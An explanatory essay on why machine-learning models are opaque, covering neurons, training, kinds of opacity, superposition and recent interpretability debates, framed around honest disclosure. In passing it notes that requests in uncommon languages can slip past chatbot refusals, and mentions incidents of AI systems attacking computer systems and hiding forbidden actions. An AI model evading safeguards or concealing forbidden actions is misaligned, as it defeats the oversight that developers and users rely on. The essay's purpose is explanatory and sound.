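# Why Experts Cannot Fully Explain Black-Box Machine Learning, and What This Means for Honest Disclosure

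## What a trained model is, and what its makers know about it

Machine learning is a way of producing software from examples. A programmer who wants a computer to spot fraudulent payments could try to write rules for spotting them. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects many past payments, marks the fraudulent ones, and runs a procedure that adjusts a mathematical formula until it sorts the examples well. The adjusted formula is the trained model. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots run on very large ones.

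The developers of larger models have every number in the formula. Given an input and a record of any random numbers the software drew, they can repeat the calculation and get the same output. But if a rejected loan applicant asks why the score was 0.31 and not 0.70, the repeated calculation may be all they can offer, and it doesn't answer the question. Researchers call a model a black box when people cannot see how it gets from input to output, because its owner keeps that secret, because it is too complicated to follow, or both. Developers have access to the whole model, so their difficulty is its complexity.

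### Neurons, layers and parameters

A model is a function, a fixed rule that turns input numbers into output numbers. For a loan applicant, the input might be a list of figures such as income and debts, and the output might be an estimated chance of repayment.

A neural network builds its function out of many copies of one small operation, the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and then bends the total. A common bend is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with inputs x1 to xn therefore computes

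ReLU(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Without the bend, a stack of neurons could do no more than a single weighted sum. The number a neuron produces is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, until the last layer gives the output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an image model in which the first layers might pick up edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects.

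The model's parameters are its weights and biases. They stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change. Anyone with the file can print both the parameters and the activations.

### A network small enough to explain

Take a network with two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), two neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

It has nine parameters, counting the biases that happen to be zero, and only four possible inputs.

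| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The table records everything the network does on these inputs, including its internal workings. A reader could check every entry and still not notice that the output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. This pattern explains the results in a way the arithmetic alone does not. Someone who knows it can say, without calculating anything, that the last row gave 0 because both inputs were on, and that switching either one off would have changed the result. They can also say what each neuron is for: h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 is above zero only when both are on, in which case multiplying h2 by −2 cancels h1.

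The explanation is true of the four inputs in the table but not of the network in general. When both inputs are 0.5, h1 is 1, h2 is 0, and the output is 1, although neither input is fully on. Anyone who offers the explanation ought to mention this limit.

### How training sets the parameters

Nobody needs to choose those nine numbers by hand. Training starts from arbitrary parameters and a loss, which is a number measuring how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent calculates, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved a little. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

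new value = old value − step size × slope.

The method for getting all the slopes efficiently, working backwards from the output through the layers, is called backpropagation.

Suppose every parameter in the small network is right except the last weight, which is −1 instead of −2. The input (1, 1) now gives 2 − 1 = 1, but the correct output is 0, so the squared error is 1. The slope of the squared error with respect to this weight is 2 × error × h2, which is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2, the output drops to 0.8, and the squared error drops to 0.64. The other three examples don't affect this weight, because h2 is zero for all of them. If the other parameters stay fixed, ten such steps bring the weight to about −1.89, and further steps bring it closer to −2.

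Training needed four examples, a measure of error and a rule for reducing it. The description "exactly one input is on" was not part of this procedure. A person supplied it afterwards, and could do so because the network was tiny.

The philosophers Duede and Davey (2024) make the same distinction between training and the trained network in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. They find nothing mysterious about training, because the method is public and students in a first course often write their own backpropagation code. They call the trained network opaque. Its weights can be inspected, but in general nobody can state the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.

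### Large language models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce a chatbot's reply. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer, in which a step called attention lets the network draw most heavily on the relevant parts of the text.

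Developers train these models in stages. In pre-training, gradient descent adjusts the parameters to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the parameters further, using examples of good answers, along with rewards and penalties. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) contrasts the simple pre-training objective, which fits in one line, with the resulting abilities, including forms of planning and multistep problem-solving that the developers do not fully understand.

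Bengio and colleagues write that such models have billions or trillions of parameters. A person reading one parameter per second would need more than 31,000 years to read a trillion. A complete table of inputs and outputs would also be too large to make, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible prompts of just twenty tokens.

The length of a computation is only part of what makes it hard to explain, as an example from Duede and Davey shows. In 1977 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the Four Color Theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their program had to check 1,834 graphs and ran for over a month. No human can go through all those steps, but Appel and Haken understood what the machine was doing at each point because they had written the rule it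 followed. Someone who trained a neural network to do the same checking might be able to say which graph it was processing, but generally not how it was judging that graph. Training produces the network's arithmetic without anyone first writing down the rule, so people have to work out afterwards what the arithmetic is doing.

Researchers do sometimes find it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. One task was to end a piece of Python code with a single or double quotation mark, whichever matched the opening one. The researchers stripped a model down to the smallest part that could still do this. A handful of components remained, which register the type of opening mark, skip over the text after it, and copy the mark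 to the end. This part still worked with the rest of the model removed, and deleting its few connections made the model fail. As with the four-row table, the researchers got from numbers to a sentence describing what they do, and these tests support the description.

It is also a very easy task. OpenAI found more complicated behaviours harder to explain completely, and large parts of the computation in these models remain unexplained, even though the models are much smaller than the leading ones. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several jobs at once. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the field's existing explanations as partial and limited to processes simpler than the high-level abilities people most want explained.

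Some of a model's abilities may have no readable description. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that expert systems (programs made of hand-written rules) had already achieved everything human-readable rules can capture forty years ago. Those abilities were not enough, so people turned to language models. The paper concludes that the valuable part of a language model must be the part that such rules cannot fully capture. Its first premise is weak. The limits of expert systems show that people could not write good enough rules in advance, but it may still be possible to extract rules from a network that already works. The quotation-mark example doesn't settle the matter, since any programmer could have written that rule in a minute. A convincing counterexample would be a readable account of something nobody knew how to program.

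### What developers know, and what they say they do not

It would be wrong to conclude that developers know nothing about their models. They know quite a lot:

- the architecture, meaning the kinds of layers and how they connect, because they chose it;
- where the training data came from and how they filtered it;
- the training objective and the algorithm that pursued it;
- every parameter, and every activation for any input they care to run;
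- how the model did on their tests, and which safety problems came up during development.

Developers mostly do not know which rules a trained network follows, so they do not know why it gave a particular answer to a particular input. This makes safeguards harder to check. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but Bengio and colleagues report that a request in a language uncommon in the training data can sometimes get past the safeguard. A developer who knew the rule behind the refusals could work out beforehand whether it extended to that language. Without knowing the rule, developers have to run tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to try.

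Developers have said openly for years that they do not fully understand how their models work. In Fortune (2021), Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said that because "we don't understand how these neural networks work" it was hard to reason about their errors, and that the networks might have weaknesses that testing had not revealed. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be. He compares the work to growing a plant. The grower chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant goes but not its exact shape. Similarly, the developer sets the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but the mechanisms that form inside the model are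 poorly understood.

OpenAI similarly wrote in November 2025 that it designs the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge, and that the result is a web of connections "that no human can easily decipher". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

The companies have a stake in what they say about their models. Amodei was asking for more people and money to go into interpretability, the study of what happens inside these models, and he said that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from it. But the admission is also partly against the company's interest, because he concedes that opacity legally bars the models from some uses, such as mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation. The February 2026 report adds separate support, since its writers had full discretion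 over the content and drew on more than 100 independent experts. The bluntest versions of the claim are overstated. Amodei's essay describes researchers tracing how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", so "we understand small parts of it" would be more accurate than "we do not understand it".

More recent reports suggest that the gap remains. By September 2026, every leading AI laboratory had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Two of those teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks since 2025. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in Nanda, Smith and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team followed on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically aimed to fully understand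 the mechanisms of neural networks and now gives priority to work that can help with safety within about eighteen months. Lindsey attributes the change largely to urgency, so it doesn't show that full understanding is impossible. One reason Lindsey gives is a growing need for forensic investigation after incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. When a model misbehaves, its developer may have to research why, much as an outsider would.

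A borrower wants to know why the bank refused a loan, a patient wants to know why the software flagged a scan, and a regulator wants to know whether a model is safe to release. What can the person answering honestly say if they have all of the arithmetic but little or none of the explanation? Honest disclosure means telling people only what one has adequate grounds to believe, including anything whose omission would mislead them, and admitting what one does not know.

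## Kinds of opacity: secrecy, lack of training and complexity

The bank employee may be unable to give the borrower an explanation for any of three reasons. The bank may have bought the model from a company that keeps the formula secret. The employee may have the formula but lack the training to read it. Or nobody may understand the model, including the engineers who trained it. These problems have different remedies. A court order could reveal a secret formula, but it wouldn't help if even the engineers didn't understand the model.

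### Opacity is always opacity to someone

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, those that bear on whether to believe the result). Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time. A payroll program can be opaque to an employee but not to the programmer who wrote it, and it can stop being opaque to the employee if they learn to program. Humphreys also defines a stronger condition, essential opacity, in which a person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, who cannot examine and justify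 every step of a large simulation.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) tries to make the vague phrase "epistemically relevant elements" more precise. It treats the process as a justification, something like an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion, and takes the relevant elements to be the steps. Someone can fail to know the steps because they have no access to them, or because they have them all but cannot check them. A justification is surveyable if it is finite and the person can check it in a finite time. Under the revised definition, a process is opaque to a person who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps. Read literally, this means the process is not opaque to someone who has every step but can't check them. But the surrounding discussion suggests that transparency requires both access and checking, so lacking either one is enough for opacity.

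What counts as a step depends on what the person already knows. Someone who understands a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, can take its result as given without tracing its internal workings. Durán and Formanek imagine a person who knows a computer's circuitry and writes a machine-code program that prints "hello world". That person can justify every step, so the program isn't opaque to them.

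Claus Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that a person can check every step and still not understand the result. Beisbart's example is "super-scientist Susan", who knows every computation in a simulation and has verified them all. She may still not see which earlier values pushed a variable above 1, or what would have happened if one of them had been different. Someone who checked the whole table for the two-input network without noticing that the output is 1 when exactly one input is on would be in the same position. Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why it produces its outcomes. This definition allows comparisons between methods, but it applies to people of average ability rather than to a particular person.

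Both ideas are useful to a borrower. If she could see and check the steps, she could catch a mistake in her file. If she understood the decision, she would know what could have changed it. A working definition of opacity that covers both is a given person's lack of access to the facts that explain or justify a system's output. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some writers use "opacity" for a property of the system and others for the situation of the people facing it. For disclosure, it makes sense to keep the person in the definition, because disclosure always has a recipient.

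### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) lists three sources of opacity, and many later writers start from it. The first is intentional secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between what machine learning does and how people think. People reason with a few named things at a time, while training settles on whatever combination of thousands or billions of parameters lowers the loss, whether or not anyone has a name for it.

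*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that Burrell separated these sources of opacity to match them to remedies. For technical illiteracy, *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests better education in computational thinking and independent experts who advise the people affected. The second suggestion seems more practical, because a borrower with a complaint doesn't need to learn to read the model herself if someone on her side can read it. Institutions can also lack expertise, as when a regulator receives all the documents but has nobody on staff who can assess them.

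To address complexity, *The Tyranny of Data?* suggests using models that people can interpret, though whether these are less accurate is disputed. It offers less against secrecy, noting only that companies and governments have an interest in keeping it. That interest can be strong. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in 2005 the voting-machine company Diebold refused to follow a North Carolina law that required it to deposit its source code with an agent approved by the state elections board.

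Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and illiteracy aside and asks what skilled people with full access might still be missing. Creel distinguishes three things they might know:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Climate models can lose it as programmers add kludges, local patches that keep the program working but have no basis in theory.
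- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists who ran the same calculation in two standard software packages discovered coding errors that their field had not known about.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could discover this by reading the program.

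Which of these kinds of transparency a person needs depends on the task, a point that *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) repeats in its summary of Creel. Using them can also lead to a different classification from the earlier definitions. Duede and Davey classify Appel and Haken's map-colouring program as transparent in both algorithm and structure, although no human could survey its run, whereas the same proof is opaque by Durán and Formanek's definition.

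A trained neural network has nearly the opposite problem. Creel notes that one can trace an input through a smaller network, neuron by neuron, and still not know what rule the network has learned. Creel counts such tracing as knowing, in a sense, how the code carries out the algorithm. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, denies that deep networks have structural transparency either, because it is unclear how the weights implement whatever algorithm the network has learned. Duede's reading seems better, because it is hard to see how anyone could know how a network carries out a rule without knowing the rule. This casts some doubt on Creel's claim that each form of transparency can exist without the others.

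### Rudin's black boxes and Müller's depths

Two other classifications largely overlap with Burrell's. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) divides black boxes into those that are too complicated to understand and those that are proprietary, and notes that some models are both. In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) distinguishes shallow, standard and deep opacity. Both classifications correspond roughly to Burrell's sources, as follows.

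| Why the person doesn't know | Burrell | Rudin | Müller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner withholds the information | Secrecy | Proprietary black box | Shallow |
| The person lacks the training to read it | Technical illiteracy | No equivalent | No clear place |
| The computation is too complicated for anyone to follow | Mismatch with human reasoning | Complicated black box | Standard |
| Nobody can foresee what the data will reveal | No equivalent | No equivalent | Deep |

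Shallow opacity affects the people a decision is about. For example, a bank tells an applicant that "the system has decided" and gives no reasons, although it could find them out if it wanted to. Müller treats this as a matter of power. Shallow opacity doesn't cover someone who has the whole formula but can't read it, so illiteracy has no clear place in the scheme.

Standard opacity also affects the analysts and programmers. Müller is not quite consistent about how permanent it is, writing in one place that it limits what experts can know "even after research" and in another that an expert can overcome it. OpenAI traced how a small model matches quotation marks, which supports the second view, at least for easy tasks.

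Müller's argument about "deep opacity" concerns data, although the name and the abstract's definition, in terms of what "the system might do", both suggest deep neural networks. Suppose a hospital strips the names from its patient records and wants to promise that nobody can work out who the patients are. Its analysts can try every method they know, but they can't try methods that nobody has invented yet or combine the records with datasets they have never seen, and one rare property may be enough to identify a person. So even analysts with perfect knowledge of current methods could not justify the promise.

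This kind of opacity can arise even when the records are in a spreadsheet, so a complete account of a neural network's internals would not remove it. It also differs from Humphreys's essential opacity, which depends on human limits. A being without those limits could survey every step of a simulation and still not know what datasets other people will publish next year. Müller mentions differential privacy as a partial solution. It adds carefully measured random noise to a database's answers, which can limit in advance what any later method could extract about one individual.

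### A secret score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a score that estimates the chance that someone will be arrested after release. American courts have used it widely in bail and parole decisions. Rudin reports that it uses more than 130 factors and that experts designed it from surveys, without any standard machine-learning algorithm. Its formula is a trade secret, but Rudin says that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) follows Rudin in classifying COMPAS as a black box only because it is secret.

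Publishing the factors COMPAS uses would immediately help judges see what it leaves out. According to Rudin, it does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

Disclosing the formula would help defendants too, if they also received their own completed questionnaires. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of 130-item questionnaires will contain at least one error. A defendant with the formula and the answers could find the error and recalculate the score. In Creel's terms, this requires run transparency as well as knowledge of the algorithm.

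Even with the formula, some people probably could not follow the score. Rudin also calls COMPAS overly complicated, and says a person can keep about seven things in mind. Rudin thinks the score is probably nonlinear rather than a simple sum of points. If so, the effect of one answer may depend on the others, so a reader may not be able to take the factors one at a time, and most defence lawyers would want a statistician to help. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that criminal courts protect the secrecy of software more than civil courts would, so getting the formula may take a change in the law.

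Even a published formula would not reveal skew in the data a score uses. Creel points out that recidivism scores often use prior arrests. Where police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, the score reflects that skew, and people can detect it only if they know where the data came from. It is unclear how much this affects COMPAS, which Rudin says does not seem to depend heavily on criminal history.

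### A public model that nobody can read

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight language model, though its developer may keep the training data secret. Duede calls such networks fully transparent in a mathematical sense yet largely unintelligible. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) gives the example of a reader who finds the number 0.42 at neuron 456 and learns nothing from it.

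Teaching doesn't solve this, because a good course in machine learning would bring a member of the public up to the level of the model's engineers, who can't explain most of its answers either. Research that works out the rules inside the network would help, first specialists and then anyone to whom they could explain the results. Publishing the model also helps somewhat, because it lets outside researchers join in. Rudin notes that people studying a complicated public model at least know its form and its variables, whereas with a secret model they may not even be able to submit inputs and see the outputs.

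### A forest of readable trees

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above a certain figure, that ends in a prediction. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who contrasts deep learning with a decision tree that "would be transparent, even if it might be complex". This description is reasonable for one tree, but less so for a forest, which may have several hundred.

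Take 500 trees that each ask an applicant ten questions. The result depends on 5,000 answers. At two seconds per answer, a person could check them all in under three hours, so by Durán and Formanek's definition the decision is not opaque to anyone with the file and a free afternoon. By Beisbart's definition it is still fairly opaque. The checker would end up like Susan, with 5,000 verified answers and little idea which of them mattered or what change would have tipped the result. Duede, borrowing terms from the philosopher John Zerilli, says that such a forest is intelligible in its parts and unfathomable as a whole. (Duede also calls forests linear, which they are not in the usual sense, but the point doesn't depend on it.)

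A borrower could learn to read a single tree in a few minutes, and with a copy of the forest she could check any branch. But to understand the whole forest, she and the bank's data scientists would both need either a smaller model to replace it or a short, true description of what the 500 trees do together, and such a description may not exist.

### What each remedy can do

Secrecy affects even experts if they work outside the company, but publication can remove it. People who lack training can be taught or can rely on an adviser. Of Burrell's three sources of opacity, only complexity still affects experts who have full access.

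One source of opacity can add to another. Rudin points out that outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a very simple model, so a company that wants to keep its model secret has a reason to make it complicated. If a court later forces the company to publish the model, the public may get a formula that nobody can follow.

The differences also affect what a bank can honestly say. "We don't know why the model refused you" may be true of a large neural network. If the bank has a readable formula but prefers not to share it, the honest answer is "we won't tell you". Calling that model a black box would mislead the borrower by hiding the bank's choice to withhold the reason.

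## Why reading a network's numbers does not explain its answers

When a bank's engineers cannot say why their neural network turned down a borrower, the cause is the network's complexity, which can take several forms. The network may have too many parameters to read. Its parts may work only in combination, or may not correspond to anything people have a word for. The best-known suggestion is that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who first described this packing, argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence.

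### Nobody gave the parts their meanings

In ordinary software, a programmer who needs an applicant's total debt stores it in a variable with a name like total_debt. Anyone who reads the code later can see what the variable is for and check that the program uses it that way. Training a network produces numbers without such names. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares this to the problem neuroscientists face in explaining how firing neurons give rise to thoughts and feelings.

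People can sometimes work out what a neuron does even when nobody has named it. The two neurons in the network that detects whether exactly one input is on had no names, and a person could still work out in a minute what each was for. So the lack of a designer explains why somebody has to do this work, but not why it is so hard.

### Size and combinations

Nobody can read a trillion parameters, and even networks small enough to read in full can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, which Jacob Hilton and others at the Alignment Research Center trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that the group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it seriously worked on has 432, few enough to read aloud in well under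 an hour, and the group failed to fully understand it.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and takes in a list of ten numbers, one at a time. At each step, every neuron receives the new number and the previous activations of all 16 neurons. The first number's effect is therefore combined with the later numbers over nine more steps before the network answers. A reader who knows every weight can follow any single multiplication, but the answer depends on the combined effect of all the weights.

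The same thing happens in the two-input network. Switching on the second input raises the output from 0 to 1 if the first input is off, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the first input is on, so the second input has no single effect. This happens because the second neuron has a threshold that keeps it at zero until the two inputs together exceed 1. A network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs that might interact like this, and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these interactions may not matter, but a researcher doesn't know in advance which ones do.

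### Spread-out concepts and neurons with several meanings

Explaining a network's answers would be easier if each neuron stood for one concept. A researcher could then label the neurons and read the weights as relations between concepts, such as "wheels and windows make a car".

A network may spread a concept over many neurons, which makes its numbers hard to interpret. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that a network's basic units are features, and that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If a feature consists of 0.6 of one neuron and 0.8 of another, someone who studies only one of them will see only part of the feature. Facts also seem to be spread out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons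 to make a language model get a fact wrong.

The opposite difficulty is that one neuron may respond to several things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, in which Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They generated images to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and these showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They explicitly denied that the neuron was detecting something subtle shared by cats and cars.

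Neurons with several meanings make the weights much harder to read. Suppose a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, and the weight between them is 0.8. As Olah and colleagues point out, that weight stands for 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can consider separately. The weight may be there because cat faces are good evidence of cats, while its effect on cars is an accident that other weights cancel out, but nobody could tell that from the 0.8 alone.

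### Superposition: three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for why training produces neurons like this has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having several features share a neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) sets out the idea, building on earlier experiments with toy networks. Two neurons and three features are enough to show how it works.

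Let the two neurons take negative as well as positive values, and draw them as the two axes of a graph. Each feature gets a direction on the graph, with an angle of 120 degrees between any two:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

(0.87 is half the square root of 3, rounded.) To store the active features, the network adds up their directions. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the two products. If only A is active, the neurons hold (1, 0), and the reading for A is correctly 1. But the reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for C is also −0.5, although neither feature is present. This unwanted reading is called interference, and it equals the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions.

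A threshold at zero removes it. ReLU turns both −0.5 readings into 0 and leaves the 1 alone, so the next layer receives exactly the right answer. With more than one feature active, things go less well:

| Active features | Neuron values | Readings for A, B, C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, with B at half strength | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
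| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A and B are both fully active, each interferes with the other, and the next layer receives both at half strength. If A is fully active and B is only half active, A's interference cancels B. If all three are active, the neurons hold the same values as when nothing is active, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

How well this works depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then two or more are active in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000, so the network can represent the third feature with little loss. If each is active half the time, two or more are active in half of all inputs, and the scheme is useless. Bricken and colleagues therefore connect superposition with sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. Most things a language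 model might need to recognise, such as a given surname or chemical, are sparse.

To someone who studies the first neuron on its own, it looks like a mix of three unrelated concepts, because its value goes up for A and down for B or C. The next layer still recovers the right feature nearly always. The neuron is confusing on its own because it is one axis of the graph, and the features lie along other directions. In a real layer with thousands of neurons, nobody knows those directions beforehand, so researchers began training separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, to try to find them.

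*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes a neuron having several meanings from a network being in superposition. Suppose a network stores only two features in its two neurons, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and the network has enough neurons for both. The cat-and-car neuron was therefore not conclusive evidence of superposition, even if Olah and colleagues described it correctly.

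### The "already clean" challenge

Cammarata now thinks they didn't. He has since joined Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable and that researchers can study them directly, without untangling them first. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports his new reading of the famous neuron, which is that it was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. The 2020 paper denied this. It is less clear how a V shape would explain the neuron's response to cat legs, and the new reading still needs to be tested with images of plain V shapes that contain no cat or car.

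Cammarata's argument about a second piece of evidence is stronger. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing "car" for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. In the example with three features, storage is useful only if the next layer reads what was stored, so if he is right, the circuit wasn't an example of superposition. He says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

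Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, in whose last layer researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He added the changes engineers have since made to the standard architecture to help deep layers learn, but kept the model's size and training data the same. He found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, rather than being the most jumbled, as they should have been if networks fold unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has separate neurons for each kind.

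This is good evidence about one family of image networks, because the size comparison could have come out the other way. The percentages are weaker evidence, since they depend on someone's judgement that a neuron is "easily interpretable", and people can find meaning in almost anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters that have learned nothing. They compare this to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found apparently meaningful brain activity. A convincing label therefore needs further testing, such as checking whether it predicts when the neuron will fire.

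For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, he notes that in 2023 the median neuron in the small model studied by Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and his own project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

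Some of the change comes from better tools and newer models, and some from a broader definition of what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this pattern recursive generalization and argues that it accounts for most of the remaining neurons that seem to have several meanings. The history makes the combination less arbitrary, but someone who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would not have predicted "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how broadly one job is defined, and doesn't think the exact number matters much.

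### Testing neurons in language models

Goodfire followed the essay in November 2026 with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. They first tested how much of the activity matters by switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

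They then traced what makes each neuron fire and what later parts of the model do with its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers say that some are genuinely polysemantic. Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- Given a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
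- When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. This test covered the neuron's strong activations.
- From the description, a model could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests resolve much of the dead-salmon worry, because a label that merely sounded right would be unlikely to pass all of them. But the 95% is less impressive than it looks, because if a neuron responds to Colorado, it isn't hard to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. Telling it from a passage about Utah would better test whether the description is precise.

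Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, found another reason why earlier researchers may have overestimated how often neurons mix unrelated concepts. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, fires on a question about password-cracking software and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". (The software is called John the Ripper.) In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons but could still be readable, because those neurons generally represented related concepts.

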